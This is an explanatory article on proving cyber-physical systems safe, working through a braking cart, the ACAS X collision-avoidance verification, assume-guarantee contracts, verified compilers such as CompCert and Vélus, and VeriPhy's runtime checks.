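# Verified models, program synthesis and contracts as ways to build safe cyber-physical systems

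## What would it mean to prove that a machine is safe in the physical world?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include cars, robots, power grids, many medical devices and modern aircraft. Such machines are decades old, but Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the name only in 2006. *Design Automation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Seshia, Hu et al., 2016) describes the subject as "the intersection, not the union" of the physical and the cyber worlds. Designing the mechanics and the software well and then connecting them is not enough, because a failure can come from how they affect each other.

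Engineers divide a cyber-physical system into a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical process under control, such as a vehicle and its surroundings. The controller is the software that reads the sensors and commands the plant. They form a feedback loop in which a command changes the plant's motion, the sensors measure the change, and the software computes its next command from the measurement. A specification is a precise statement, usually a mathematical one, of what the whole system must do or must never do.

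Engineers usually check a machine against its specification by testing it. A mathematical proof that the machine cannot do certain harmful things is stronger, and researchers have found three main ways to work toward one. Engineers can generate the code from a model they have already proved safe, compute the controller directly from the specification, or combine components under contracts that define what each must do for the others. All three work on simple parts, but building a complex verified machine is much harder.

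### The cart

Most of the difficulty appears in a small example, in which a cart rolls along a straight track toward an obstacle and must stop before reaching it. The cart's position is *x*, its speed is *v*, and the obstacle is at *m*. The cart can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at up to *B*. Its software reads the sensors and issues a new command at least once every ε seconds (ε is the Greek letter epsilon, which usually stands for something small). Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, teach the problem with a car and a stop sign. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a vehicle and an obstacle, as here.

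In the simplest model the software has two commands: set the acceleration *a* to *A*, or set it to −*B*. Between commands the cart moves according to

*x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1, for as long as *t* ≤ ε and *v* ≥ 0.

The prime mark means "rate of change", and *t* is a clock that restarts at zero with each command. The condition *v* ≥ 0 is needed because brakes stop a real cart, whereas the equations alone would send it into reverse. A model like this is a hybrid system because it combines discrete software steps, in which *a* changes instantly, with continuous motion, in which *x* and *v* change smoothly.

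The delay makes the problem awkward. Suppose ε is a tenth of a second and the cart is moving at 10 metres per second. If the software tells the cart to accelerate, it may cover more than a metre before the next command, and it will then be going faster and need more room to brake. So the controller needs a rule, stated in terms of *x*, *v*, *m*, *A*, *B* and ε, for when the cart may still accelerate. According to *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), engineers are good at listing the possible commands and writing down the physics, but exact rules of this kind are much harder to find, and most initial designs are wrong.

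### What counts as safe

"The cart never reaches the obstacle" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as that the cart gets close enough to *m* to unload. Both matter, because a cart that never moves satisfies the safety property but never unloads.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains a logic for writing such requirements down. In that logic the cart's safety property looks like this:

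`start → [(controller; plant)*] x < m`

The star means that the controller and the plant take turns any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole line therefore means that if the starting conditions hold, *x* is less than *m* after every possible run. Since a run may end at any moment, *x* must stay below *m* throughout. For liveness, the logic has a companion symbol that means "after at least one run". This establishes only that the cart can get to the unloading point and doesn't guarantee that it will.

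The model also deliberately leaves open which command the software picks when the rule permits both. One proof then covers every controller that stays within the rule, whether its programmer cared about saving energy or a smooth ride.

Choosing the property takes judgement too. No controller can prevent a person from deliberately walking into the cart. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) therefore uses "passive safety", which requires only that the robot come to a full stop before any contact. If everything that moves obeys this rule, there are no collisions. Otherwise, something may still hit the robot, but only while the robot is standing still. Someone who hears that a robot "has a proof of safety" could easily assume that the proof rules out all collisions.

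### Testing and proof

A test sends the cart down the track once, from one position, at one speed, with one pattern of delays between commands. Position, speed and delay can all vary continuously, so any finite number of tests leaves infinitely many cases untried. Testing takes especially long when a machine already fails rarely. Kalra and colleagues concluded in 2016 that a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to establish its reliability by testing alone. Xiang and colleagues, who cite that result, put the time needed at tens or hundreds of years, depending on fleet size.

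A proof can cover infinitely many cases because it does not go through them one at a time. The main device is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and that therefore always holds. Platzer uses a bouncing ball as an example. Someone drops a ball from height *H*, and the claim is that it never rises above *H*. Write *h* for the ball's height, *v* for its speed and *g* for the strength of gravity. A suitable invariant is

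2*gh* = 2*gH* − *v*², with *h* ≥ 0.

At the moment of release, *h* equals *H* and *v* is zero, so the equation holds. While the ball is in the air, any change in height comes with a change in speed that keeps the two sides equal. A bounce reverses the ball's direction but leaves *v*² unchanged. Since *v*² is never negative, the equation implies that *h* can never exceed *H*, however long the ball keeps bouncing.

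Trying to prove the claim also reveals hidden assumptions. If the ball starts with an upward push, the claim is false, so the proof has to assume that *v* is zero at the start. Someone arguing informally could easily leave out that assumption without noticing.

The cart's requirement, *x* < *m*, cannot itself serve as the invariant, because a cart one centimetre short of the obstacle at full speed satisfies it but a moment later does not. The proof needs a stronger condition that takes speed into account. Quesel and colleagues point out that a fully automatic proof method that works for all hybrid systems is provably impossible, so engineers cannot count on a program to do the proving for them. In practice, people often supply the key ideas, especially invariants, and a proof assistant checks the steps. In KeYmaera X, the proof assistant for Platzer's logic, the soundness of proofs depends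 on a core of under 2,000 lines of code.

That core belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply but has not been proved correct itself. It is called "trusted" because people have to rely on it. KeYmaera X also uses outside programs to settle questions of arithmetic, and those usually belong to the trusted base as well.

The largest assumption in a safety proof is normally that the model is accurate. Platzer points out that renaming the bouncing-ball file "car" and proving it again makes no actual car safer. The model is inaccurate even for balls, since it assumes that they lose no energy when they bounce. The cart proof assumes that the brakes will deliver a deceleration of *B* on a wet track as well as a dry one. If an assumption like this is false, the proof can be mathematically correct and still give no protection. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan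 and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats safety as a joint property of the system, its environment and the assumptions that people make about the environment.

A recent study of Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles, shows how wide the gap between model and machine can be. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, proved safety and liveness properties for a simplified model of the program that steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. A more faithful model contained trigonometry that made the proofs difficult, so the simplified model allows any steering and speed choices within certain limits instead of calculating them exactly. Ishii then ran the real software in two simulators and checked whether its behaviour stayed within what the model permits. The software reached its targets to within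 roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. The proofs apply only to the model, and the evidence that Autoware matches it comes only from the recorded simulator runs.

### Three routes to a proof

Starting from a model is part of a wider practice called model-based design, which the car and aviation industries already use. Engineers write the cart down as a hybrid system, prove that it stops before *m*, and then turn the model's controller into a program. The hard part is making sure the proof still holds for the program. Bohrer and colleagues name several gaps between a model and a running system. The model uses real numbers with unlimited precision, which a chip can't represent. Its differential equations are only approximate descriptions of real motion. It may also permit several commands at a given moment, while running code has to issue exactly one. Their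 tool, VeriPhy, turns a proved model into machine code, and they tried the result on an ordinary commercial robot that has to avoid obstacles.

Synthesis removes the need to guess the controller's rule. CESAR, a tool by Kabra and colleagues, starts from a sketch that specifies the physics, the available commands and the property to protect, but leaves blanks for the rules. Their example is a train that must stop before the point where its permission to travel ends, which is the same problem as the cart's. The tool treats control as a game. One player tries to keep the train safe by choosing between accelerating and braking. The opponent tries to cause a violation by choosing how long the train moves before the next command, up to the permitted delay. A position and speed form a safe state if the controlling player can always win from there, and a command is acceptable if it is certain to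 leave the train in a safe state. The tool fills in the blanks accordingly, making the rules as permissive as it can. It must also leave at least one command available in every safe state, because the controller always needs a command to give.

Contracts help engineers reason about a cart whose components come from different suppliers. A sensor measures the cart's position, a controller issues its commands, and a brake slows it down. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component will deliver, provided that its surroundings meet certain conditions. The sensor's contract might guarantee a position correct to within five centimetres, assuming the cart is not shaking too hard. The brake's might guarantee a deceleration of *B*, assuming commands arrive in time. The controller's contract then guarantees that the cart stops before *m*, assuming the sensor and the brake meet their contracts.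 If the contracts are compatible and each component meets its own, the cart's safety follows without anyone having to analyse the whole machine at once.

None of these approaches gets very far without the others. CESAR needs a model of the physics, and it produces a formula that somebody still has to turn into code. VeriPhy starts from a finished proof, so it needs a rule and an invariant, and synthesis is one way to find them. Seshia and colleagues observe that synthesis recurs throughout model-based design, including in verification, where engineers need to find invariants and contracts. CESAR and VeriPhy also take numbers like *B* as given. In a real cart, whoever made the brakes has to promise that value, and a contract can record the promise and its conditions. The contract is only as good as the evidence that the component meets it, and for a controller that evidence is again a model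 and a proof.

### Correct parts, dangerous whole

Suppose that hard braking tips the cart forward and shakes the sensor. The controller brakes at full strength, as its contract allows. The shaking violates the sensor contract's assumption, so that contract no longer guarantees an accurate position. The controller's guarantee to stop the cart depends on receiving accurate positions, so it no longer applies either. The cart may hit the obstacle even though every component has met its specification.

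*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated warehouse robot that has to keep 0.40 metres away from a worker crossing its path. The robot locates people by combining camera images with laser scans, and the result is accurate only while the robot turns slowly enough for the two to line up. A controller that turns faster can meet its own requirement and still make the location data it relies on inaccurate. Testing the controller alone does not reveal this, because such tests usually replace the other components with ideal stand-ins that have no assumptions to violate. The paper proposes calculating the controller's requirement from the contracts of the neighbouring components, so that it includes the limit on turning even if no engineer thought to add it.

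Another kind of failure occurs when a component treats a report as exact and up to date although it is neither. This can happen without any fault, because the system keeps changing after a measurement is taken. *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (2019) joins separate proofs about a controller and a plant into a proof about the whole. Its example is a water tank whose level keeps changing between measurements, so the combined proof needs an extra condition that relates the true level to the last one measured. A proof about the cart needs the same kind of condition for its position.

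### Safety and security

So far this section has covered safety, which concerns accidental harm. Security concerns harm by an adversary, which changes both the assumptions an engineer may make and the properties that need proving. Representing an attack on the cart can take only a small change to the model. Xiang and colleagues use separate variables for a vehicle's true speed and the speed its sensor reports, and the ordinary model has a line that sets them equal. To represent an attack on the sensor, they delete that line, so the reported speed can take any value. The track, brakes and software stay the same, but a proof that relied on the deleted line no longer applies. Researchers have carried out a real sensor attack, altering a vehicle's distance measurements by shining a laser into its sensor. One property worth proving is that a compromised sensor cannot affect whether the cart is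 safe. This means that if the cart is safe without the attack, it remains safe under it, but it doesn't establish that the cart is safe without the attack. Engineers can sometimes prove this property for systems whose safety no current method can prove or disprove.

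## How can a design be proved safe before any code is written?

To prove anything about the cart, an engineer first has to describe it in a language with an exact meaning. Differential dynamic logic, the logic that Platzer explains, includes one. Its programs, known as hybrid programs, look like ordinary software except that a differential equation can be one of the statements. The cart takes three lines:

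```
( ( (?ok; a := A) ∪ a := −B );
  t := 0;
  { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ v ≥ 0 } )*
```

The assignment `a := A` changes the acceleration at once. The question mark tests the condition `ok` and discards the run if it is false. The symbol ∪ is a choice that can go either way, and a semicolon means "and then". The third line is the cart's motion, which can last for any length of time while the condition after the & sign stays true (∧ means "and"). As before, the star means repetition. The condition `ok` is a placeholder for the missing rule about when the cart may accelerate.

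A badly placed test can hide a crash because a discarded run counts as neither safe nor unsafe. Suppose braking also had a test, and the cart reached a state where both tests failed. The model would contain no further runs from there, so the proof would succeed even though a real cart would keep rolling. Quesel and colleagues advise that a test should fail only where the real system could not take that branch. Braking has no test here because the cart can always brake.

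KeYmaera X proves a claim about such a program by breaking the program into parts. A choice is safe if both branches are safe. A test becomes an assumption, so the accelerating branch only has to be safe when `ok` is true. An assignment becomes a substitution, so −B replaces *a*. For the loop, the engineer supplies an invariant and must also prove that it implies the cart is safe.

In simple cases like the cart's, the proof comes down to a set of inequalities about real numbers. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can settle any question of this kind, but in the worst case the running time grows doubly exponentially as the formulas become more complicated.

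### The cart's braking rule

At speed *v*, full braking takes *v*/*B* seconds and covers a distance of *v*²/2*B*. The cart has *m* − *x* metres left. So it can still stop in time if

*v*² ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x*).

This is the invariant. Since *v*² is never negative and *B* is positive, it implies that *x* is at most *m*. (Writing < instead of ≤ here and in the rule below gives the strict *x* < *m* of the previous section, and the argument is otherwise the same.)

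Accelerating is riskier because of the delay before the next command. After ε seconds the cart will be moving at *v* + *A*ε and will have covered *v*ε + *A*ε²/2 metres. It must still be able to stop from there, so the invariant has to hold for the new speed and position:

(*v* + *A*ε)² ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x* − *v*ε − *A*ε²/2).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives the rule for `ok`:

*v*² + (*A* + *B*)(*A*ε² + 2ε*v*) ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x*).

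*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) uses the same condition, arranged differently, for a car that must not overshoot its goal. Their proof tool, Kaisar, calculates the predicted speed and position automatically. It then only has to check the longest possible delay, because a car that would be safe after accelerating for the full ε seconds is also safe at every moment before that.

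Suppose a cart is moving at 10 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and receives a command every 0.1 seconds. If it brakes at once, it stops in 10 metres. If it accelerates instead, it travels 1.01 metres before the next command and reaches 10.2 m/s, from which it needs another 10.404 metres to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if it has at least 11.414 metres left. With between 10 and 11.414 metres left, the cart is still safe but must brake immediately. If commands came every 0.5 seconds, it would need at least 17.35 metres to accelerate safely.

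### Invariants in place of solutions

The derivation above relied on solving the equations of motion, which is easy for a cart but infeasible for many other machines. Engineers can avoid solving them by using a differential invariant, a condition that stays true as the system moves. They can prove that it stays true from the rates of change alone, without knowing where the system will be at any particular time.

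The cart's margin is 2*B*(*m* − *x*) − *v*², and the invariant holds as long as the margin is not negative. While the cart brakes, *x* grows at rate *v* and *v* falls at rate *B*. Both 2*B*(*m* − *x*) and *v*² therefore shrink at rate 2*Bv*, so the margin stays constant, and a cart that has enough room when it starts braking continues to have enough. While the cart accelerates, the margin shrinks at rate 2(*A* + *B*)*v*. Over a full delay, it shrinks by (*A* + *B*)(*A*ε² + 2ε*v*), which is the extra term in the rule for `ok`.

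The advantage is clearer for motion in a circle. Bohrer and Platzer use the equations *x*′ = *y*, *y*′ = −*x*, whose solutions are sines and cosines. Tarski's result does not cover arithmetic with these functions. The proof can avoid them because the rate of change of *x*² + *y*² is 2*xy* − 2*yx*, which is zero, so a point that starts on the circle stays on it.

Some true conditions can't be proved this way. For example, if *x* starts positive and *x*′ = −*x*, then *x* decays toward zero without ever reaching it. The condition *x* > 0 always holds, but *x* is always falling, so its rate of change alone doesn't prove that it stays positive. One solution is to introduce an extra variable *y* with *y*′ = *y*/2, chosen so that *xy*² = 1 at the start. The product *xy*² never changes, so it remains 1, which is possible only if *x* is positive. Logicians call *y* a differential ghost because it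 appears in the proof but not in the machine.

According to Platzer, devices like this one let the logic prove every true invariant of a differential equation and disprove every false one, provided ordinary real arithmetic can express the invariant. This helps with checking a proposed invariant, but it doesn't make it easy to find one strong enough to prove the whole system safe.

### Computing every reachable state

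Reachability analysis is the main alternative. A tool starts from a set of states, such as all positions between 0 and 1 metre and all speeds between 9 and 10 metres per second. It computes the set of states the cart can reach a moment later, then the next set, and so on. Exact sets soon become too complicated to handle, so the tool encloses each one in a simpler, larger shape called an over-approximation. If these shapes never touch the obstacle, the cart can't hit it. If they do, either the cart is unsafe or the shapes are too large, and a person has to inspect the possible counterexample to find out which.

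The limit on automatic proof applies here too. Quesel and colleagues call the problem "not even semi-decidable", which means that no program can prove every safe system safe, even with unlimited time and no need to answer for unsafe ones. Tool builders therefore restrict the systems their tools accept. Uppaal handles models in which every continuous variable is a clock, and can always determine whether they are safe. SpaceEx handles systems whose equations are linear or nearly so. Flow* accepts nonlinear equations but establishes safety only up to a fixed time.

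Bohrer and Platzer reported in 2021 that SpaceEx could handle more than 100 variables. That figure applies only to linear equations, and few interesting machines are linear throughout. The cart's motion is linear, but its rule for accelerating contains *v*², so an engineer would have to replace the rule with linear pieces. The number of pieces can grow quickly. *Towards CPS Verification Engineering* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2020) mentions a translation into SpaceEx that turned a single sine function into 40 modes.

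Theorem proving usually takes more human work than reachability analysis, but it can give a more general result. KeYmaera X can leave *A*, *B*, ε and *m* as symbols, so a single proof covers every cart with positive values for them, over unlimited time. A reachability tool typically works with particular numbers or ranges. It is often the better choice early on, when the design probably contains mistakes and the engineer mostly wants to find them.

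### An aircraft collision-avoidance system

Researchers have also used KeYmaera to study a complicated system that other people designed. In the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. TCAS has prevented many collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. The FAA later started work on a successor, ACAS X, for more crowded skies that would also contain drones.

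ACAS X is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These distances define a flat cylinder around each aircraft that no other aircraft should enter. The system gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It has 16 such advisories for encounters with a single intruder, and it can also report that no action is necessary.

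ACAS X takes its advice mainly from a very large table. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to different outcomes with certain probabilities. They gave a near collision a large negative score and an advisory a small negative score, because needless alerts distract pilots. A computer then calculated the expected score of every action at every point on a grid of possible situations. In flight, ACAS X estimates the scores between grid points from the neighbouring ones and chooses the best action, with some corrections for factors such as nearness to the ground.

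The table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, far too many to put into a hybrid program. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore left the table out of the proof. They worked out the conditions under which each advisory would be safe, proved them correct, and then compared them with the table.

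Suppose a descending pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model assumes that she pulls up with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until she reaches that rate. The lowest compliant path is a parabola followed by a straight line, and any other compliant path lies on or above it. If the intruder is always below the puck or to one side of it as the puck moves along this lowest path, the aircraft can't come too close, however the pilot chooses to comply. The intruder positions that meet this condition make up the advisory's safe region.

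The safe region has the same role as `ok` in the cart's program. In the model, the system may issue an advisory only if the intruder is in that advisory's safe region. The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies, both aircraft move, and the loop repeats. The team proved that no near collision can occur in this model if the aircraft start in a safe region, even if the advice changes many times. A second version allows for the pilot's reaction time.

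The team behind the ACAS X proof needed two formulas for each region. One describes the sliding puck directly, using the phrase "for all times", and is convenient for proofs. The other splits the region's boundary into cases, each with an inequality that a computer can check quickly. The team proved that the two formulas are equivalent. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and presents a method for generating the second kind of formula automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the safety proof from one formula to the other.

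The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points in a version of the table called run 13. With a three-second delay before the pilot responds, 97.7% of the points were either safe or unresolvable. That figure overstates the share of safe points because it includes the unresolvable ones, where no available advisory met the safety condition. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed the check although another would have passed.

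In one of these cases, two aircraft approach each other head-on from 4,000 feet apart. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending, and the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing. If both continued, they would pass through each other's altitude long before they met. But the table's advice is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft are within 67 feet of each other vertically. The main cause was inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

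Many of the 15 billion cases were less worrying. The check required every advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, but the developers objected that ACAS X often deliberately starts with mild advice and strengthens it if the danger grows. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) responded by calling an advisory "safeable" if it is already safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. They also proved regions for safeable advisories and repeated the comparison, which took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react.

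In one of the remaining cases, two descending aircraft are closing slowly, and the table's advice to one of them is to keep descending. That aircraft is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest later advisory calls for only 2,500, so it cannot get out of the way in time. An initial instruction to climb would have worked.

These results don't prove ACAS X safe, because the theorems are about the regions and the comparison with the table is only a test, though a very thorough one. It covers only the grid points, and between them interpolation can select an action that isn't the best one at any corner of the cell. The comparison also leaves out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight and assumes perfect knowledge of where both aircraft are. Some counterexamples may be harmless, since the team proved its conditions sufficient for safety but not necessary. Still, the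 work gave the developers specific faults to fix and many difficult test cases. Simulations had independently found at least one of the same faults. Another proposal was to check each advisory against the safe regions during flight, as the tool ModelPlex checks running controllers against their models.

Another large assumption was that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed it by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who make their own decisions. They proved that the pilot with ACAS X has a winning strategy, meaning a way to avoid the collision whatever the other pilot does within certain limits. These limits are unavoidable because nobody can guarantee an escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

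### Finding the model and the invariant

The ACAS X proofs describe an encounter with only a few physical quantities, mainly the distance between the aircraft, their difference in height and their speeds. But the arithmetic involved 18 variables, and Jeannin and colleagues spent most of their effort on simplifying it. A computer could in theory have derived the quick formula for each region from the slow one, but the algorithms of the time would have taken too long, so people worked it out from the geometry. The 2022 method automates that step for this kind of problem, but someone must first choose the path that matters. Platzer's 2019 overview lists nonlinear arithmetic at larger scales as an important open challenge.

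Building the model is just as hard. A faithful model of an aircraft would include turns, aerodynamics, sensor errors and several intruding aircraft at once. The ACAS X team left these out to make the proof feasible, and each omission weakened the guarantee. Müller and colleagues call building valid models from components one of the biggest bottlenecks in applying formal methods to cyber-physical systems. They found that existing tools support the proof fairly well, but help much less with dividing a system into parts that are easier to verify, or with checking a model against independent data before anyone spends months on a proof.

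For a large nonlinear machine, somebody has to find a model simple enough to reason about and accurate enough to be useful, as well as an invariant strong enough to prove safety. Language models may be able to take over some of this work, but no method yet does it reliably.

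## How can code be generated so that the proof still holds?

If a programmer writes the cart's rule for accelerating in C by hand, the proof does not automatically cover that program. One reason is that the model's speed *v* is a real number with unlimited precision, while a controller stores it in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, or in fixed point, which counts some small unit in whole numbers. Suppose the cart's computer uses signed 16-bit integers, which go no higher than 32,767, and measures speed in centimetres per second. At 182 cm/s, *v*² is 33,124, which doesn't fit, and on many processors the result wraps round to −32,412. The rule allows the cart to accelerate when its left-hand side is small enough, so a negative number there could let the cart accelerate towards the obstacle when it is unsafe to do so.

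The cart moves continuously but its software only samples that motion, so the proof holds only if the program finishes sensing, calculating and commanding within ε on every cycle. If the software also solves equations of motion, for example to predict where something will be, it has to approximate the solution in small steps, and each step adds some error.

The choices that the model leaves open are the easiest gap to close, since any permitted choice is safe. *HyPLC* (Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer, 2019) translates hybrid programs into code for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run pumps and valves. It turns open choices into if-then-else statements, and Garcia and colleagues prove that the translation preserves safety. It also translates controller code into hybrid programs, so engineers can add a model of the plant to existing code and verify the two together.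 In the water-treatment example, other engineers had chosen by experiment the water levels at which the valves open and close, and the proof replaced those numbers with formulas. But Garcia and colleagues assume that the controller's floating-point numbers behave like real numbers, so the arithmetic gap remains.

### Programs that run in steps

Most control software repeatedly reads its inputs and computes its outputs. Lustre is a programming language built around this cycle, and SCADE is its industrial version. Each Lustre variable is a stream, an endless sequence with one value per step. Lustre is a "dataflow" language because a program consists of equations between streams, and "synchronous" because all the streams advance together, as if each step's calculations took no time.

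Suppose the cart's designers don't want it to jerk between accelerating and braking near its limit. Once it starts to brake, it should keep braking until it stops:

```
node latch(ok, stopped : bool) returns (brake : bool);
let
  brake = not ok or ((false fby brake) and not stopped);
tel
```

The expression `false fby brake`, where `fby` means "followed by", is false at the first step and then equals the previous step's value of `brake`. The cart therefore brakes if the rule forbids accelerating now, or if it was braking a step ago and has not yet stopped. It brakes more often than the model requires, but the model always permits braking, so the safety proof still applies.

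A compiler first gives the delay its own equation, `last = false fby brake`, and reserves a memory cell for `last`. It then sorts the equations so that the program computes each value before using it, and updates the memory at the end:

```
static bool last = false;

bool step(bool ok, bool stopped) {
    bool brake = !ok || (last && !stopped);
    last = brake;
    return brake;
}
```

A simple outer loop calls `step` once per cycle. The compiler must reject an equation like `x = not x`, where a value depends on itself within a single step. According to *A denotational semantics for a verified synchronous compiler* (2024), Lustre's design guarantees that running time and memory use have limits engineers can work out in advance, which helped the language spread in critical systems.

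In MathWorks's Simulink, engineers draw blocks and connect them with lines, and the diagram can include continuous physics as well as software. Lustre has a mathematical definition, but for a long time the main way to find out exactly what a Simulink diagram meant was to run MathWorks's simulator. Without an independent definition to compare the generated code with, it is hard even to state what would make a code generator correct. Researchers have since written formal definitions for large parts of Simulink. In *Mars 2.0*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues note that Simulink and several other commercial tools still rely on simulation to check the code they generate.

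### Trusting the generator

The most thorough approach is to prove that a compiler is correct for every program it accepts. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and others developed at Inria, the French computer science institute. Its main theorem applies when the source program has no undefined behaviour, meaning operations to which CompCert's formal definition of C gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. If CompCert successfully compiles such a program, then

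behaviours(compiled program) ⊆ behaviours(source program).

A behaviour is the sequence of a program's interactions with the outside world, together with whether the program finishes or runs forever. The symbol ⊆ means that everything the compiled program can do is something the source program could have done. The source program may have behaviours that the compiled program lacks, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. So if the source program never accelerates the cart when the rule forbids it, the compiled program doesn't either. Testers have found bugs in CompCert, but in parts that the theorem doesn't cover.

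Correct compilation also preserves a program's mistakes. The C standard leaves overflow in signed integers undefined, but CompCert defines it as wrapping round. If the cart program's *v*² is too large to store, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the compiled program gets the same wrong number. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) notes that even a perfect translation does not stop a program's own arithmetic from overflowing on a small industrial controller. The tool therefore checks for overflow separately, using the processor's word size and the range of values its inputs can produce.

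Vélus extends CompCert's guarantee to Lustre. Bourke, Brun and colleagues prove in *A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre* that running the generated assembly code repeatedly produces the streams that the Lustre equations define. *The CoCompiler* (2025) describes how Vélus first simplifies the equations, much as in the latch example, then turns streams into stored state, and finally produces a form of C for CompCert to compile. Vélus can also generate a second entry point that prints the outputs at each cycle for testing, but the proof does not cover it.

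SCADE's code generator, KCG, relies on qualification instead. The supplier documents how it specified, built and tested the tool, and regulators accept this documentation as a reason to trust the output, although it doesn't prove anything about the code.

Checking each translation after it happens often takes less work than proving the compiler correct. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* for Copilot, a stream language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. One of their examples is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and turns the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. In the generated C, the stream of readings becomes an array of five numbers, and each call to `step` overwrites the oldest.

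CopilotVerifier proves that the array and the stream match at the start and that every step preserves the match. This invariant establishes a bisimulation between the two programs, meaning that each can match every step of the other. The C code therefore calls the same functions with the same values as the Copilot program at every step. The tool also checks that the C code either cannot crash or crashes only when the Copilot program would.

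The checks found bugs in Copilot's compiler. Some made memory access unsafe. In another, the function that returns a number's sign gave 0 for an input of 0 in Copilot but 1 in the generated C. Scott and colleagues built the tool in just under a year, whereas CompCert and CakeML, another verified compiler, took several people many years. However, users have to run the check for each new program, and it can fail or never finish. The tool also checks the program in LLVM, an intermediate language, so its proof doesn't cover the final machine code.

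### VeriPhy, from the model to the machine

Compiling a controller correctly does not make it safe, because none of these compilers deals with the motion of the cart. VeriPhy, the tool by Bohrer and colleagues, starts from a proof about the controller and the physics together. Their main example is a robot that drives along a corridor toward an obstacle at distance *d*. It is slow enough that the model lets the software set its speed directly, up to a maximum *V*:

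```
( ( (?d ≥ εV; v := *; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V) ∪ v := 0 );
  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε } )*
```

The statement `v := *` assigns *v* any value, and the test after it discards values outside the permitted range. The robot may drive only if it could travel at full speed for the whole delay ε without reaching the obstacle. The engineer first proves in KeYmaera X that *d* never becomes negative.

VeriPhy does not choose the robot's speed. An ordinary controller does that, and it can be in any language and have no proof. The generated program checks each of its decisions before passing them to the motors. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, produces the conditions to check. Write *v*⁺ for the speed that the controller proposes. The proposal is acceptable if some run of the model's controller could have produced it, and ModelPlex reduces this requirement to plain arithmetic:

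(*d* ≥ ε*V* and 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*) or *v*⁺ = 0.

The full formula also includes bookkeeping, such as checking that the timer restarts. ModelPlex generates a proof along with the formula, so nobody has to trust that it did the reduction correctly. If a proposal fails the check, the program sends the command *v* = 0, which always passes.

A further condition tests whether the world is behaving as the model assumes. After the robot has moved for a time *t*⁺ and its sensor has measured a new distance *d*⁺, the program checks that

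0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε and *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(ε − *t*⁺).

The model predicts an exact new distance, *d* − *vt*⁺, but a real sensor will almost never report that value. The safety proof needs only the weaker condition above, which requires enough room to keep moving at the current speed for the rest of the delay. The check fails if the software was too slow or the obstacle has come too close. The program then reports a violation and hands over to the user's emergency code. VeriPhy cannot guarantee safety at that point because an assumption of the proof is false.

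Both conditions are still about real numbers. VeriPhy evaluates them with interval arithmetic, which represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound, here a pair of 32-bit integers. A comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the robot needs at least 5.5 centimetres to keep driving and the distance is between 5.4 and 5.7, the comparison is unknown, and VeriPhy treats it as a failure and stops the robot. A result too large for 32 bits becomes infinity instead of wrapping round, so the overflow in the cart example would make the cart brake. Bohrer and colleagues prove that any condition that is true in interval arithmetic is also true of the real numbers inside the intervals.

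The last step is to express the checking program in CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML whose compiler has been proven correct down to machine code. The final theorem is that if the sensors and motors work as described, the robot stays safe for as long as the program runs without reporting a violation or running out of memory.

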